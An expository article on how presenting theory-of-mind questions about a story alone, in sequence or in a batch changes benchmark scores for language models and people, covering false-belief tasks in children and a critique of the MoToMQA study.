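# Asking Questions About a Story Alone or in Sequence: What Benchmark Scores Measure

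## What changes when each question about a story is asked alone

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a language model's score on it is the share it answers correctly. Many benchmarks of reading and social reasoning consist of short stories with several questions about each. Researchers usually give the model a story with one question, record the answer, and start over with the same story and the next question. *ToMBench* (2024), a test of social reasoning, follows this format, with several options to choose from for each question. Human test-takers more often get the questions one after another, and they remember the earlier questions and their own answers. When people and models score differently, some of the gap may come from this difference in procedure.

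A model that starts afresh has no such memory. It has its context, meaning the text before it when it answers, and it has what it learned in training. Context fragmentation is the splitting of a set of questions about one story so that the model answers each without the earlier questions and answers. (The term has an older meaning in language modelling: Dai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer-XL*, used it for text cut into fixed-length segments, which leaves a model short of context at the start of each segment.)

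Asking each question alone should matter most where one question builds on another. The standard examples come from research on theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to oneself and others. A first-order belief is a character's belief about the world, and a second-order belief is a character's belief about what another character believes. Some studies also count the reader as a level, so their order numbers are one higher.

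Here is a story with both, adapted from a type that Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, wrote for testing models:

> Sally and Anne are in the kitchen. Sally puts the milk in the fridge and goes out to the garden. Anne moves the milk to the pantry. Sally sees the move through the window, and Anne does not know that Sally saw it.

Where is the milk? It is in the pantry. Where does Sally think it is? She also thinks it is in the pantry, because she watched Anne move it. Where does Anne think Sally thinks it is? Anne thinks Sally believes it is in the fridge, because as far as Anne knows, that is where Sally last saw it.

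### Three ways to ask, and two kinds of history

Suppose an experimenter wants the model's answer to the question about Anne. In each mode, the context starts with the story exactly as printed above, followed by the text shown for that mode in the table.

| Mode | Text after the story |
|---|---|
| Asked alone | Where does Anne think Sally thinks the milk is? |
| Asked in sequence | Where is the milk? In the pantry. Where does Sally think the milk is? In the pantry. Where does Anne think Sally thinks the milk is? |
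| Asked in a batch | Answer all three questions. 1. Where is the milk? 2. Where does Sally think the milk is? 3. Where does Anne think Sally thinks the milk is? |

In its survey software, *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) calls asking each question alone "single-item presentation" and calls the other modes "sequential" and "battery."

Asking questions in a batch resembles asking them in sequence. The model writes its response from left to right, so when it reaches the question about Anne's belief, its own answers about the milk and Sally are already in the context. The difference is that in a batch, every question is in the context before the model writes its first answer.

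The earlier questions and answers in the context are the history, and there are two ways to fill it. An own-answer history keeps whatever the model said, errors included. A correct-answer history contains the benchmark's correct answers, whatever the model would have said. Li, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Ditch the Gold Standard*, wrote the two down formally for conversations about a text passage, and their notation carries over to stories. Let $S$ be the story, $Q_1$ the first-order question and $Q_2$ the second-order question. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the model's answers, and let a star mark the correct ones. For the second-order question there are then three different probabilities of a correct answer:

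- alone: $P(A_2 = A_2^* \mid S, Q_2)$
- with a correct-answer history: $P(A_2 = A_2^* \mid S, Q_1, A_1^*, Q_2)$
- with an own-answer history: $P(A_2 = A_2^* \mid S, Q_1, A_1, Q_2)$, averaged over the answers $A_1$ that the model gives to $Q_1$

An invented example shows how far apart these can lie. Suppose a model gets the first-order question right 90% of the time. Asked alone, it gets the second-order question right 60% of the time. With a correct first-order answer in the context that rises to 80%, and with a wrong one it drops to 30%. Its score with its own answers is then

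$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.75.$$

So the same model scores 60% when the question is asked alone, 75% when it sees its own earlier answers, and 80% when it sees correct ones. All three figures are accurate, but the model scores below people who got 70% on the first and above them on the other two. The share of stories with both answers right (a "story score") rises from 54% when the questions are asked alone, if the two answers are independent, to 72% in sequence with the model's own answers. That is an 18-point rise, compared with 15 points for the single question.

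With these invented numbers, asking the questions in sequence helps only because the model is good at the first-order question. If it answered that question correctly with probability $p$, its second-order score with its own answers would be $0.3 + 0.5p$, which is higher than the 60% it scores on the second-order question alone only when $p$ is above 0.6. A model with 40% first-order accuracy would score 50% in sequence, ten points lower than alone.

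The example also assumes that the 80% is the same whether the model wrote the correct first answer or the experimenter pasted it in. This is safe for a single story if the wording is the same, because the context is then identical. The assumption is less safe across a whole benchmark, because the stories on which a model gets the first question right are probably the easier ones. Pasting correct answers into the harder stories as well could give a figure below 80%.

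### What a history can add

Most obviously, a history can supply an intermediate result. To work out what Anne thinks Sally thinks, a reader has to establish who saw the milk move and who knows about it. A model with the answer "Sally thinks it is in the pantry" in its context need not work out again that Sally saw the move. This should help most when a model answers without writing out any reasoning. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked for the sum of the numbers for several words. Without written reasoning, even the very large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add the numbers for more than six words in one response.

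But a first-order answer is only partly helpful, because Sally's belief contains no information about what Anne knows of it. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model records who saw what and a program then works out the nested beliefs, looking up each nested perspective separately. When the program instead stepped through the characters' first-order beliefs, average accuracy fell by 39.9 percentage points.

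Earlier questions can also hint at what matters. "Where does Sally think the milk is?" suggests that Sally's belief may differ from the facts, regardless of the answer that follows. An experimenter could measure the effect of the hint alone by keeping the earlier questions in the context and deleting the answers.

When questions are asked in sequence, a model may also copy an earlier answer. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, planted wrong answers in earlier turns and asked the same question again. They tested seven small open-weight models on graduate-level science questions with four options each. After five planted repetitions, between 65% and 94% of the models' wrong answers were the planted one, compared with about a third if the models had picked among the wrong options at random. Accuracy also dropped for stronger models, by an average of 37% for GPT-4.1, Claude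 Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on spatial reasoning problems. On ToMBench, three small models with three planted errors in the history scored between 10% and 41%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on that benchmark raised this to between 29% and 49%, and the same training with planted errors in the histories raised it to about 70%, which suggests that the histories caused much of the low accuracy. But a repeated question gives a model more reason to repeat its answer than a new question about the same story does, so these figures are a poor guide to how often copying happens in an ordinary sequence.

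Finally, a model can build on an error in the history without repeating it. Sinha and colleagues tested this by having models keep a running total over many turns and editing the record so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. They scored each update separately, so a model that added correctly to a wrong total still got credit. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as the share of errors in the record rose, even for models with over 200 billion parameters. But Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, which are trained to reason in writing before they answer, stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Keeping a running total is very different from answering questions about a story, but if the same is true of questions about beliefs, the 30% in the invented example is too pessimistic for reasoning models.

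### The copying problem

Copying deserves more attention than the rest because it can raise a score as easily as lower it. Consider three versions of the milk story, which correspond to the three types that Nematzadeh and colleagues used:

| | Sally sees the move and Anne knows it | Sally does not see the move | Sally sees the move and Anne does not know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the milk? | pantry | pantry | pantry |
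| Where does Sally think it is? | pantry | fridge | pantry |
| Where does Anne think Sally thinks it is? | pantry | fridge | fridge |

The middle column is the ordinary false-belief story, in which a character is wrong about the world because she missed something. Its first-order and second-order answers are the same, so a model that has just answered "fridge" about Sally can repeat that answer about Anne and be right without using any information about Anne. In the right-hand column, the story from the start of this section, repeating the previous answer gives "pantry", which is wrong.

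Suppose a model gets the first-order question right 90% of the time and simply repeats that answer for the second-order question. It would score 90% on second-order belief in the ordinary false-belief story. In the right-hand story it would score 10%, because there are only two places to choose from and the repeated answer is right exactly when the first answer was wrong. A benchmark made up mostly of ordinary false-belief stories would therefore show a large benefit from asking in sequence that has nothing to do with reasoning about nested beliefs.

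Coincidences of this kind are common in existing benchmarks. You and colleagues audited Hi-ToM, a benchmark with questions up to the fourth order. In 66.7% of its second-order questions, the correct answer matches either the outer character's own belief (Anne's, in the milk story) or the object's real location. At the fourth order, 85.0% of the correct answers match the answer to some shallower question or the real location. They also found that in ToMi, another benchmark, each layer of belief rests on a different event in the story in only 36.2% of the second-order questions. In the rest, a single event settles both layers, so a reader can answer without telling them apart.

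The wrong answer that a model could copy from a history is one that models tend to give anyway. You et al. wrote new questions in which every layer does depend on a different event, and tested two open-weight models on them, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. In most second-order errors, the model gave the inner character's own belief. For the milk story, that would be "pantry", the word that a sequence puts into the context just before the question about Anne.

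### The case for asking alone and the case for asking in sequence

Asking each question alone rules out carry-over, which is any effect of earlier questions or answers on a later answer. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) sets aside the problem of question order because each of its test cases has only one question. No question can give away the answer to another, as "Does Anne know that Sally saw her?" would if it came before the question about Anne's belief. If a question contains a mistake, the experimenter can correct it and run it again without rerunning the questions that came after it. Asking questions alone can also take less computing time, because the context doesn't grow with each question and answer. Kreutner and colleagues used a little over a third as much computing time to ask sixteen survey questions alone as to ask them in sequence.

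Carry-over can be large even between unrelated questions. Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context*, gave models graduate-level science questions after long stretches of other material. GPT-4o got 52.4% right with nothing before the question, but 35.5% after 64,000 tokens (word pieces) of quiz questions on subjects such as history and law. Most of that loss seems to have come from having the instructions only at the very top of the context, because accuracy rose to 51.0% when the experimenters repeated them just before the science question. After the same amount of unrelated chat, however, accuracy was 45.8%, even though the instructions were right next to the question.

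Asking each question alone prevents one answer from influencing another, but it doesn't make the scores fully independent, because a model that misreads a story is likely to miss several of its questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) makes this point about reading-comprehension benchmarks and recommends clustered standard errors, which account for the correlation between scores within a story. If a benchmark had 100 stories with five questions each, and the five scores for a story always agreed, it would contain 100 independent observations instead of 500. The correct standard error would then be about 2.2 times the one calculated by treating all 500 scores as independent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) adds that this correction is unreliable for small benchmarks and offers a Bayesian method that models the clusters directly.

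The main argument for asking in sequence is that people get the questions that way. Participants remember earlier questions, so the only way to ask people each question alone is to give each one to a different person. Small differences in procedure do affect people's scores. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) reports an experiment with 120 participants. Half read a statement and then answered a question about it without looking back, and they got 73.0% right. The other half had the statement and the question on one page and did better, in line with the 90% that an earlier study had reported. A model always has the story in its context, so the participants who could look back are the fairer comparison.

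To match human conditions, the history should contain the model's own answers. A participant who gets the question about Sally wrong goes on to the question about Anne with that mistake uncorrected. Li and colleagues make a similar point about models in ordinary use, which never have the correct answers to earlier questions and have to continue from their own.

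## How children and adults are questioned about a story

*Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than ten story benchmarks of theory of mind, found that most of them descend from psychological tests. Psychologists designed the best-known of those tests for young children. An experimenter who tells a child a story can stop to ask a question, retell a part the child has misunderstood, or repeat the crucial fact just before the key question, so the child need not carry a mistake forward.

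In the Sally-Anne task, an ordinary false-belief story, Anne moves a marble from Sally's basket to her own box while Sally is out. The experimenter asks where Sally will look for the marble, then where it really is and where it was at the beginning. The last two are control questions, which catch children who said "basket" by luck or lost track of the story. They come after the belief question, so they can't help children answer it. Many second-order tests put the control questions first, where they can also act as hints.

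Nematzadeh and colleagues adopted memory and reality questions as controls for models because a model may answer a single question correctly by luck. But in the harder of their two datasets, each test story ended with only one question, because questions nearer the beginning have fewer distracting sentences before them and are easier. The memory and reality questions therefore became separate test items instead of parts of a sequence.

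### The ice-cream van

The standard second-order test comes from Perner and Wimmer (1985), who acted out a story for children aged five to ten. John and Mary see an ice-cream van in the park, and the ice-cream man says he will be there until later in the afternoon. Mary goes home. The man then decides to leave and tells John that he is going to the church. On the way he runs into Mary and tells her too, but John doesn't know that. The experimenter asks where John thinks Mary will go for ice cream, and the correct answer is the park. The experimenter also asks control questions, such as whether Mary knows that the van is at the church.

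The arrangement is the same as in the milk story where Sally sees the move and Anne does not know that Sally saw it. A child who repeats "church", the answer to the control question about Mary, therefore gets the test question wrong.

Typically developing children pass first-order tests at about four. Perner and Wimmer found second-order success at six and seven when the experimenter prompted the child to infer John's belief about Mary before asking the test question. Later accounts tend to cite the age without mentioning the prompt, including those by Nematzadeh and colleagues and by Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan (1994) in *A Second Look at Second-Order Belief Attribution in Autism*. Whether a model can be compared with "a seven-year-old" on this evidence therefore depends on whether it was prompted too.

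Psychologists disagree about why children pass second-order false-belief tasks later than first-order ones. *Second-order false-beliefs, language and logic* (Blackburn, Braüner and Polyanskaya, 2015) describes the two positions. On the "conceptual change" view, children must discover that a belief can be about another belief. On the "complexity-only" view, they need no new concept but struggle because the story is long, the question is grammatically awkward, and there are many facts to remember. If complexity is the only obstacle, an easier procedure should let younger children pass.

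### The birthday puppy

Sullivan, Zaitchik and Tager-Flusberg (1994) tested preschoolers aged from just over four to just over five. Almost half of them answered a second-order question correctly and could justify the answer. Blackburn and colleagues call the gap between first-order and second-order success in this study the narrowest ever reported.

Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan printed the script of a story based on that task. It runs as follows, somewhat shortened:

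| What the child hears | What the experimenter asks | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mom has hidden a puppy in the basement for Peter's birthday. To keep it a surprise, she tells him that she got him a toy. | What did Mom really get Peter? | A puppy |
| Peter goes to the basement for his roller skates and finds the puppy. Mom does not see him. | Does Peter know that Mom got him a puppy? | Yes |
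| (nothing new) | Does Mom know that Peter saw the puppy? | No |
| Grandma phones and asks Mom whether Peter knows what he is getting. | What does Mom say to Grandma? | That he doesn't know |
| A reminder that Mom does not know what Peter saw. Grandma then asks what Peter thinks he is getting. | What does Mom say to Grandma? | A toy |
| (nothing new) | Why does Mom say that? | For example, because she doesn't know that Peter saw the puppy |

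The third question is officially a language check, to see whether the child can follow a sentence with one clause inside another. But it also asks for the fact on which the test question depends. The child then has to apply that fact to answer the question about Grandma's first inquiry. Even a child who got both questions wrong hears the fact in the reminder before the final question.

This story is also shorter than the ice-cream story and has fewer characters, places and episodes. Its plot depends on a deliberate lie, and its test question avoids the form "Where does John think that Mary thinks...?" Because so many things changed at once, we cannot tell from the younger children's success which change mattered.

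A child may even reach the right answer, "a toy," just by remembering the lie Mom told Peter at the start. Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan gave this story and a similar one about a chocolate bar to 12 autistic participants and 12 participants with intellectual disabilities, all of whom had passed a first-order test. Of the 29 correct answers to the belief questions, participants justified 16 by mentioning the deception and only five by saying something like "Mom does not know Peter saw the birthday puppy." Nobody spelled out the full second-order reasoning. Justifications that mention the deception are weaker evidence of nested reasoning than the scores alone suggest, although the researchers accepted them as appropriate and understanding a deception may well involve understanding what the deceiver believes.

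Seven of the autistic participants and eight of the others passed the belief question in both stories. In an earlier study by Baron-Cohen (1989), none of ten autistic participants passed the ice-cream test. Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan attribute the better results to a lighter information-processing load, but the participants were different and the questioning had changed along with the story.

### Simpler stories or better questions?

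In the first experiment of *Simplifying second-order belief attribution* (Coull, Leekam and Bennett, 2006), children aged four to seven reasoned better on a less demanding test than on the original. In the second experiment, half of the stories had a second-order ignorance question before the belief question. For the ice-cream story, such a question would be whether John knows that Mary has heard about the move. Asking it improved the children's answers to the belief question, and Coull and colleagues describe this effect as "superseding" the effect of reduced demands.

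Simplifying the story helps, but a good part of the gain that Sullivan and colleagues reported probably came from the questions. It is hard to say how much, because the puppy story also includes a reminder that gives the child the answer to the ignorance question. The reminder could help even a child who ignored the question itself.

Children do better with the extra question, even though it makes the session longer and gives them one more thing to process. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the complexity-only view. It doesn't support conceptual change either, because a concept that a single question can bring out was presumably there already. More plausibly, some children have the concept but don't think to use it until a question points them to what John doesn't know.

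Asking other kinds of questions first seems to have much less effect. In *Mental files theory of mind*, children heard a story in which the experimenter moved an object while a character called Max was away. They then answered a memory question, a reality question, a first-order question and a second-order question, always in that order. The second-order question was whether Max would say that he knew where the object was, and the correct answer was yes, because Max believed he knew. The children got 96% of the memory and reality questions right, but of the 102 children who passed at least one first-order question, 70 failed the second-order question in both stories.

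One type of story in *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* has three locations, so a child's answer shows whether the child is reporting the facts, a character's own belief, or what another character thinks that belief is. The experimenters asked reality and first-order questions first and kept the pictures in view, but gave no feedback. Only 17% of the second-order answers were correct, and the errors were mostly first-order answers. When asked where Ayla thinks Murat will look for the chocolate, a child would typically say where Murat would actually look.

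Language models tend to make the same error, as You and colleagues found, and so would a child who copied the answer to a preceding first-order question. Neither of these two studies of children compared the sequence with a second-order question asked alone, so they can't show whether the first-order question helped a little, hurt, or had no effect. They do show that answering the first-order question correctly is far from enough to get the second-order question right. "Questions about the same story" is too broad a category for designing a sequence for models, because a question about what Mary believes may well affect the next answer quite differently from a question about whether John knows what Mary has heard.

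### What happens after a wrong answer

Experimenters also differ in what they do when a child fails a control question. In *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind*, a study that used the puppy and chocolate-bar stories, the experimenter repeated the essential parts of the story and asked the control questions again. In *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Moral Judgment*, the experimenters gave children the ice-cream story in writing and asked the second-order question only if the child passed a memory question and a reality question.

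Other researchers deal with the problem when they score. *Desires and beliefs* gives credit for a second-order answer only if the child also got the first-order question and at least two control questions right, so a child who misunderstood the story counts as a failure. *The social dimension of mindreading* excludes participants who failed either of two control questions, which removes those who misunderstood the story from the denominator.

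In *Mental files theory of mind*, 32 of the 129 children (25%) passed at both levels. If the researchers had dropped the 27 children who failed both first-order questions, the same 32 would have been 31% of those remaining. This modest six-point difference comes entirely from the choice of whom to count, and it could be larger in a less reliable group.

A model's second-order score normally covers every story, including those it misread. To compare it with a human pass rate that excludes comprehension failures, one would have to exclude the model's failures by the same rule. An own-answer history suits a comparison with participants whom nobody corrects, but a correct-answer history is closer to a procedure in which the experimenter repeats the story and the question until the child gets it right.

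### The booklet task

In the theory-of-mind booklet task, an experimenter goes through an illustrated story with a child, asking questions and correcting answers along the way. Richardson and colleagues (2018) used the task in a brain-imaging study of children aged three to twelve. According to *CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that is based on the booklet, the questions range from simple desires and beliefs to sarcasm, moral blame and second-order reasoning. Some ask the child to predict what a character will do, and others ask why a character did something.

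In an item that Chen and colleagues wrote on this pattern, the questions alternate with parts of the story. Leo tells his mother that he wants a red race car, then changes his mind and shouts that he wants a blue robot, but the shop is noisy and she doesn't hear. In the script, the experimenter then asks what Mom thinks Leo wants. The experimenter confirms a correct answer, or responds to a wrong one by explaining that Mom didn't hear and still believes he wants the race car. The story then continues. The cars are sold out, so Mom buys a robot instead and tells Leo she is sorry that the shop had run out of the toy he asked for. The experimenter then asks why she says that.

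By then the listener knows what Mom believes, whatever the first answer was. The history contains the listener's own answer, right or wrong, followed by the correct one, so it differs somewhat from both an own-answer history and a correct-answer history. An early mistake loses one point but needn't lead to mistakes on later questions. A good answer about the apology is weak evidence that the listener could have worked out Mom's belief without help.

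Some items don't make sense without the child's earlier answer. In one, the child says whether they prefer an apple or chocolate. The experimenter replies that Sam likes the other one better and asks which snack Sam will pick. The correct answer is the snack the child didn't choose, so the question has no correct answer when asked alone.

Feedback can also carry over from one story to the next. *Teaching Children to Attribute Second-order False Beliefs* describes a training study with children aged five to six. One group heard whether each answer was right and what the correct answer was, and another group also got an explanation. Both groups improved, but because both had feedback, comparing them doesn't show how much practice alone would have helped. The researchers argue that repeated feedback leads children to switch from first-order to second-order reasoning. If so, a child's score late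 in a session with corrections partly reflects what the child has learned during the session.

### Questions inserted in a text

Research on adults, by contrast, has mostly tested whether questions placed in a text help people remember it. In *Learning from Written Instructive Materials*, Rothkopf (1966) had students read a long factual text with questions either before or after the sections that contained the answers. Questions in both positions improved later memory for the facts they covered, but only those placed after a section also improved memory for other facts in the text.

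The second benefit is less dependable. Hamaker (1986), in *The Effects of Adjunct Questions on Prose Learning*, reviewed the experiments that followed and found a clear benefit for the material asked about but only small effects on unrelated material, which could be slightly negative when factual questions came before the text. A later meta-analysis of questions asked before a text, *Guessing as a Learning Intervention* by St. Hilaire, Chan and Ahn (2023), similarly found a moderate gain for the material asked about and almost none for the rest. Readers who know what to look for presumably attend to that and read the rest no more carefully than they otherwise would.

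These experiments measure memory for facts, so they provide little direct evidence about inferring what one character believes about another. They do suggest that the benefit of a question is narrow. Answering a question about Mary should help a child remember where Mary was, but should not particularly help the child remember what John saw.

The timing of a question matters for a different reason in language models, which are usually designed to process each word using only the words before it. A question that comes after the whole story can't change how the model processed the story, although it can influence which parts the model uses to answer. A question inserted halfway could affect how the model processes everything after it. Moving all of a booklet's questions to the end therefore changes the test, even if they stay in their original order.

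### Remembering the story and having it in view

A child who hears the ice-cream story has to answer from memory, perhaps with pictures to help, so a memory question tests whether the child still remembers a fact. When a model has the story in its context, a wrong answer means that it failed to find the fact or misunderstood the question.

Few of the human errors in these tests come from forgetting the facts, however. The children in *Mental files theory of mind* rarely missed a memory or reality question, but most still failed the second-order questions. In an experiment by Kinderman, Dunbar and Bentall (1998), adults remembered the facts of the stories but made errors on about 20% of questions up to the fourth level of nesting and about 60% at the fifth. Each question had two options, so guessing would have produced errors on 50%.

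Recalling one fact is easier than keeping several in mind while combining them. A child may know where the van went and that Mary heard about it, yet forget one fact while thinking about the other. In *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind*, working memory predicted how well children handled second-order beliefs. An earlier question can reduce how much has to be kept in mind at once, and for a person it can also refresh a fading memory of the story.

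People and models may not gain equally from a sequence of questions, even when the questioning is identical. If people gain more, part of the difference could be that the sequence lets them rehearse the story, which a model doesn't need to do. In the adult study behind the MoToMQA benchmark, the story stayed on the screen for some participants and was hidden from others, to test the effect of having the text in view.

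## One question per person: the MoToMQA study

In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) made the comparison between people and models fairer by asking people each question in isolation, as they did with the models. They collected 29,259 responses, each from someone who read one story and judged one statement about it.

The MoToMQA benchmark (Multi-Order Theory of Mind Question & Answer) follows the format of the test that Kinderman, Dunbar and Bentall gave to adults in 1998. It has seven new stories of about 200 words, each with three to five characters. Each story comes with 20 true-or-false statements. Ten are about what the characters think, want or feel. The other ten are about facts in the story and control for comprehension and memory.

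The participants were adults in the UK with English as a first language. The experimenters asked them to read the story twice and blocked the button to the next screen for the first 60 seconds. Participants then saw one statement, chose "true" or "false", and explained their choice. Each model likewise received a story together with one statement, with nothing carried over from earlier calls. One version of the prompt included an instruction to read the story twice "in your head". The experimenters compared the probabilities the model gave to "true" and "false" as its next word, and counted the more likely one as its answer.

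Street and colleagues limited each person to one statement "to prevent them from learning across trials", since the models could not learn across trials either. This required a very large sample. If each participant had judged all 20 statements about a story, about 1,460 people would have produced the same number of responses. By contrast, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) kept many items in one chat in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*.

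### Scores by order

The study counts the respondent as a level, so "Sally thinks the milk is in the pantry" is an order-2 statement, and an order-3 statement corresponds to second-order belief.

| Order in the study | Nominal order as counted here | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | first | 100% | 100% | 96.4% |
| 3 | second | 94.6% | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| 4 | third | 73.2% | 78.6% | 82.1% |
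| 5 | fourth | 82.1% | 76.8% | 98.2% |
| 6 | fifth | 92.9% | 71.4% | 82.1% |
| All | | 88.6% | 84.3% | 90.4% |

The experimenters tested Flan-PaLM, an instruction-trained Google model, in February 2023 and GPT-4 in January 2024, so both are old models by now. Three others did much worse. PaLM scored 59.3% overall, GPT-3.5 scored 52.5%, and LaMDA scored exactly 50% because it answered "true" to everything. Even when each question was asked alone, its wording still affected the weaker models' answers. PaLM answered "true" 73.2% of the time when the options were worded "true or false", and 47.1% when they were worded "false or true".

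Each percentage for a single order is out of 56 answers, because the experimenters used 14 statements per order, each in four versions of the procedure. For people, each of the 56 is the answer that the majority gave. GPT-4's lead over people on second-order belief is therefore 53 right answers to 52. At order 6 it leads by six answers, which two statements could produce on their own. Street and colleagues found no significant difference at order 6, though they found people significantly better than both models at order 5. They still write in their abstract that GPT-4 exceeds adult performance at order 6, and they repeat the claim in the journal version, which kept the title *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2026).

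People also did better at order 5 than at order 4, which is odd if deeper nesting is harder. Street and colleagues suggest that a new cognitive process may take over at order 5. A simpler explanation would be that a few order-4 statements were awkward, but the researchers report in the journal version that they found nothing unusual about those statements.

### With and without the story in view

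Some participants could still see the story when they judged the statement, and others could not. On statements about mental states, participants scored 92.1% with the story visible and 88.6% without it. On factual statements, they scored 99.3% and 95.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Street and colleagues used the participants who could not see the story as the baseline for the models, because the wording of their instructions matched the model's prompt exactly. But the model had the story in its context, so the participants who could see the story seem a fairer baseline. With the matching prompt, GPT-4 scored 87.9%, which is 0.7 points below the people without the story and 4.2 points below the people with it. Both gaps are small (4.2 points is six answers out of 140), so neither overturns the finding that GPT-4 was roughly level with people on this test.

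Having the story in view could make a substantial difference to individuals without changing the human score. If hiding the story lowered the share of people who got each statement right from 85% to 65%, the majority would still be right every time, and the human score would stay at 100%.

### A majority is not a typical person

If the responses were spread evenly, about 52 people judged each statement in each version of the procedure, while a model gave one answer. To make the two comparable, Street and colleagues reduced the human responses to one verdict per statement, which was "true" if more than half of the people had said "true" and "false" if fewer than half had.

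Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 people judge each of five statements, and 95, 90, 60, 55 and 45 of them answer correctly. The average person is right 69% of the time, but the human score is 80% because the majority is right about four of the five statements. A model that gets four statements right would match the human score, although it did 11 points better than the average person. If ten people switched from the right answer to the wrong one on the fourth statement, the average would fall by only two points, to 67%, but the human score would fall to 60%. The same model would then score 20 points above "humans".

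So where most people are right, the majority's score is harder to match than a typical person's. If 51 people each independently had a 60% chance of being right, their majority would be right about 93% of the time. This makes GPT-4's overall result more impressive than "adult level" suggests. Using the majority also has an advantage when the participants are strangers filling in a five-minute online survey, because a few careless answers won't change it.

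The effect reverses when most people disagree with the answer key. At order 6, this happened in 10 of the 56 cases, and GPT-4 could gain an advantage over people only in those cases, by giving the official answer. The readers may have been mistaken, but when most of about fifty fluent adults reject the official answer, the statement may also be ambiguous.

Street and colleagues had tried to remove ambiguous statements beforehand. In a pilot study with 1,440 people, they found 17 statements on which people did relatively poorly, judged 15 of them ambiguous, and reworded 14 statements and one story. This was sensible, but it probably raised the human score a little, because they looked for problems only where people had done badly. The clearer wording presumably helped the models too.

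The models' answers went through the same reduction, since a model that gave "true" a probability of 51% got as much credit as one that gave it 99%. The study therefore compared a crowd's most common answer with a model's most probable answer. We can't use it to work out what share of adults GPT-4 outscored, because each participant judged only one statement and was marked right or wrong. The share of people who got each statement right, averaged across statements, would be a better summary, and anyone can now calculate it from the published data.

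*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) argues for comparing models with the whole spread of human answers, and for measuring how unsure each person is. In its own study, 117 people answered questions from nine benchmarks, two of them tests of theory of mind. They rated every option from 0 to 100 rather than choosing one, so they could show when they were torn between two answers, which a true-or-false answer doesn't allow.

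### How much nesting do the statements require?

The most serious criticism is that people and models alike may be able to judge the statements correctly without following every level of nesting. Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023), in *Is Recursive “Mindreading” Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?*, examined the family of tests that MoToMQA imitates. They took a statement with nine levels of nesting from an earlier test and wrote out the 16 shorter statements that result from following the chain only part of the way from either end. Fourteen of the 16 were false, like the full statement, so a reader who gave up halfway would usually still have answered correctly.

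They then wrote stories in which shortcuts mostly lead to wrong answers. In one, a child's drawing changes place several times, and family members know about different moves and plans. Participants had to say where Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks the drawing is. Gran thinks it is in Mum's study, but Dad thinks Gran thinks it is in the kitchen, and so on up the chain. Participants had seven options and could still see the story on the screen. They got 80% of the fifth-order questions right on the older stories and 17% on the new ones, where guessing would give 14%. The new stories have more characters, and one of them is much longer, so shortcuts may not account for the whole difference.

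You et al. (2026) audited MoToMQA by having a language model mark the story event that establishes each layer of a nested belief. If Sally and Anne watch the milk being moved together, that one event establishes both what Sally thinks and what Anne thinks Sally thinks. The order-3 statements rested on an average of 1.07 events, so the two layers rested on different events in only one of the 14 statements. The average at order 6 was two, and no statement in the benchmark needed more than three. In 10 of the 21 true statements with at least three layers, the nested mental state was stated outright in the story.

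The numbering also exaggerates the depth of the hardest statements because it counts every mental-state verb, including verbs that stand side by side instead of one inside the other. By You and colleagues' count, the statements at both orders 5 and 6 have only three or four nested layers, so "fifth" in the table above overstates their depth. These counts depend on a model's annotations and may contain some errors, but they would have to contain many for the claim that MoToMQA tests very deep nesting to hold.

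When You and colleagues wrote questions in which every layer does rest on a different event, four frontier models averaged 44.6% on second-order belief and 21.9% on fifth-order belief in September 2026. With extended thinking, the fifth-order average rose to 57.9%. These models are much newer than GPT-4 but scored well below its 94.6% on second-order belief, on open-ended questions that are harder to guess. The human and model scores on MoToMQA are comparable with each other, because people and models judged nearly identical statements, but they are weak evidence of how deeply either can reason.

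A further criticism is that equal scores would not show that a model reaches its answers the way people do. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) distinguish between giving the same answers as people and arriving at them by the same computation. They count the MoToMQA study among the evidence that models give the same answers. Street and colleagues cite this distinction in the journal version and acknowledge that they didn't examine how the models reach their answers. They also dropped the original abstract's claim that the best models "have developed a generalised capacity for ToM".

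### What isolated answers leave out

Asking each person only one question prevents carry-over between questions, but it also means we can't tell whether any one person has a consistent picture of a story. Suppose 70% of one group know where Sally thinks the milk is, and 70% of another group know where Anne thinks Sally thinks it is. If one group had answered both questions, the share with both right could have been anything from 40% to 70%. Because the same model judged all the statements, we can count the stories on which it got everything right (a story score), but there is no human story score to compare it with.

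For the same reason, the factual statements can't be used the way control questions are used in tests of children. Nobody who judged a statement about mental states also judged a factual one, so the researchers could not exclude people who had misread the story. They could only compare group averages. People got 97.5% of the factual statements right, and GPT-4 got 94.3%.

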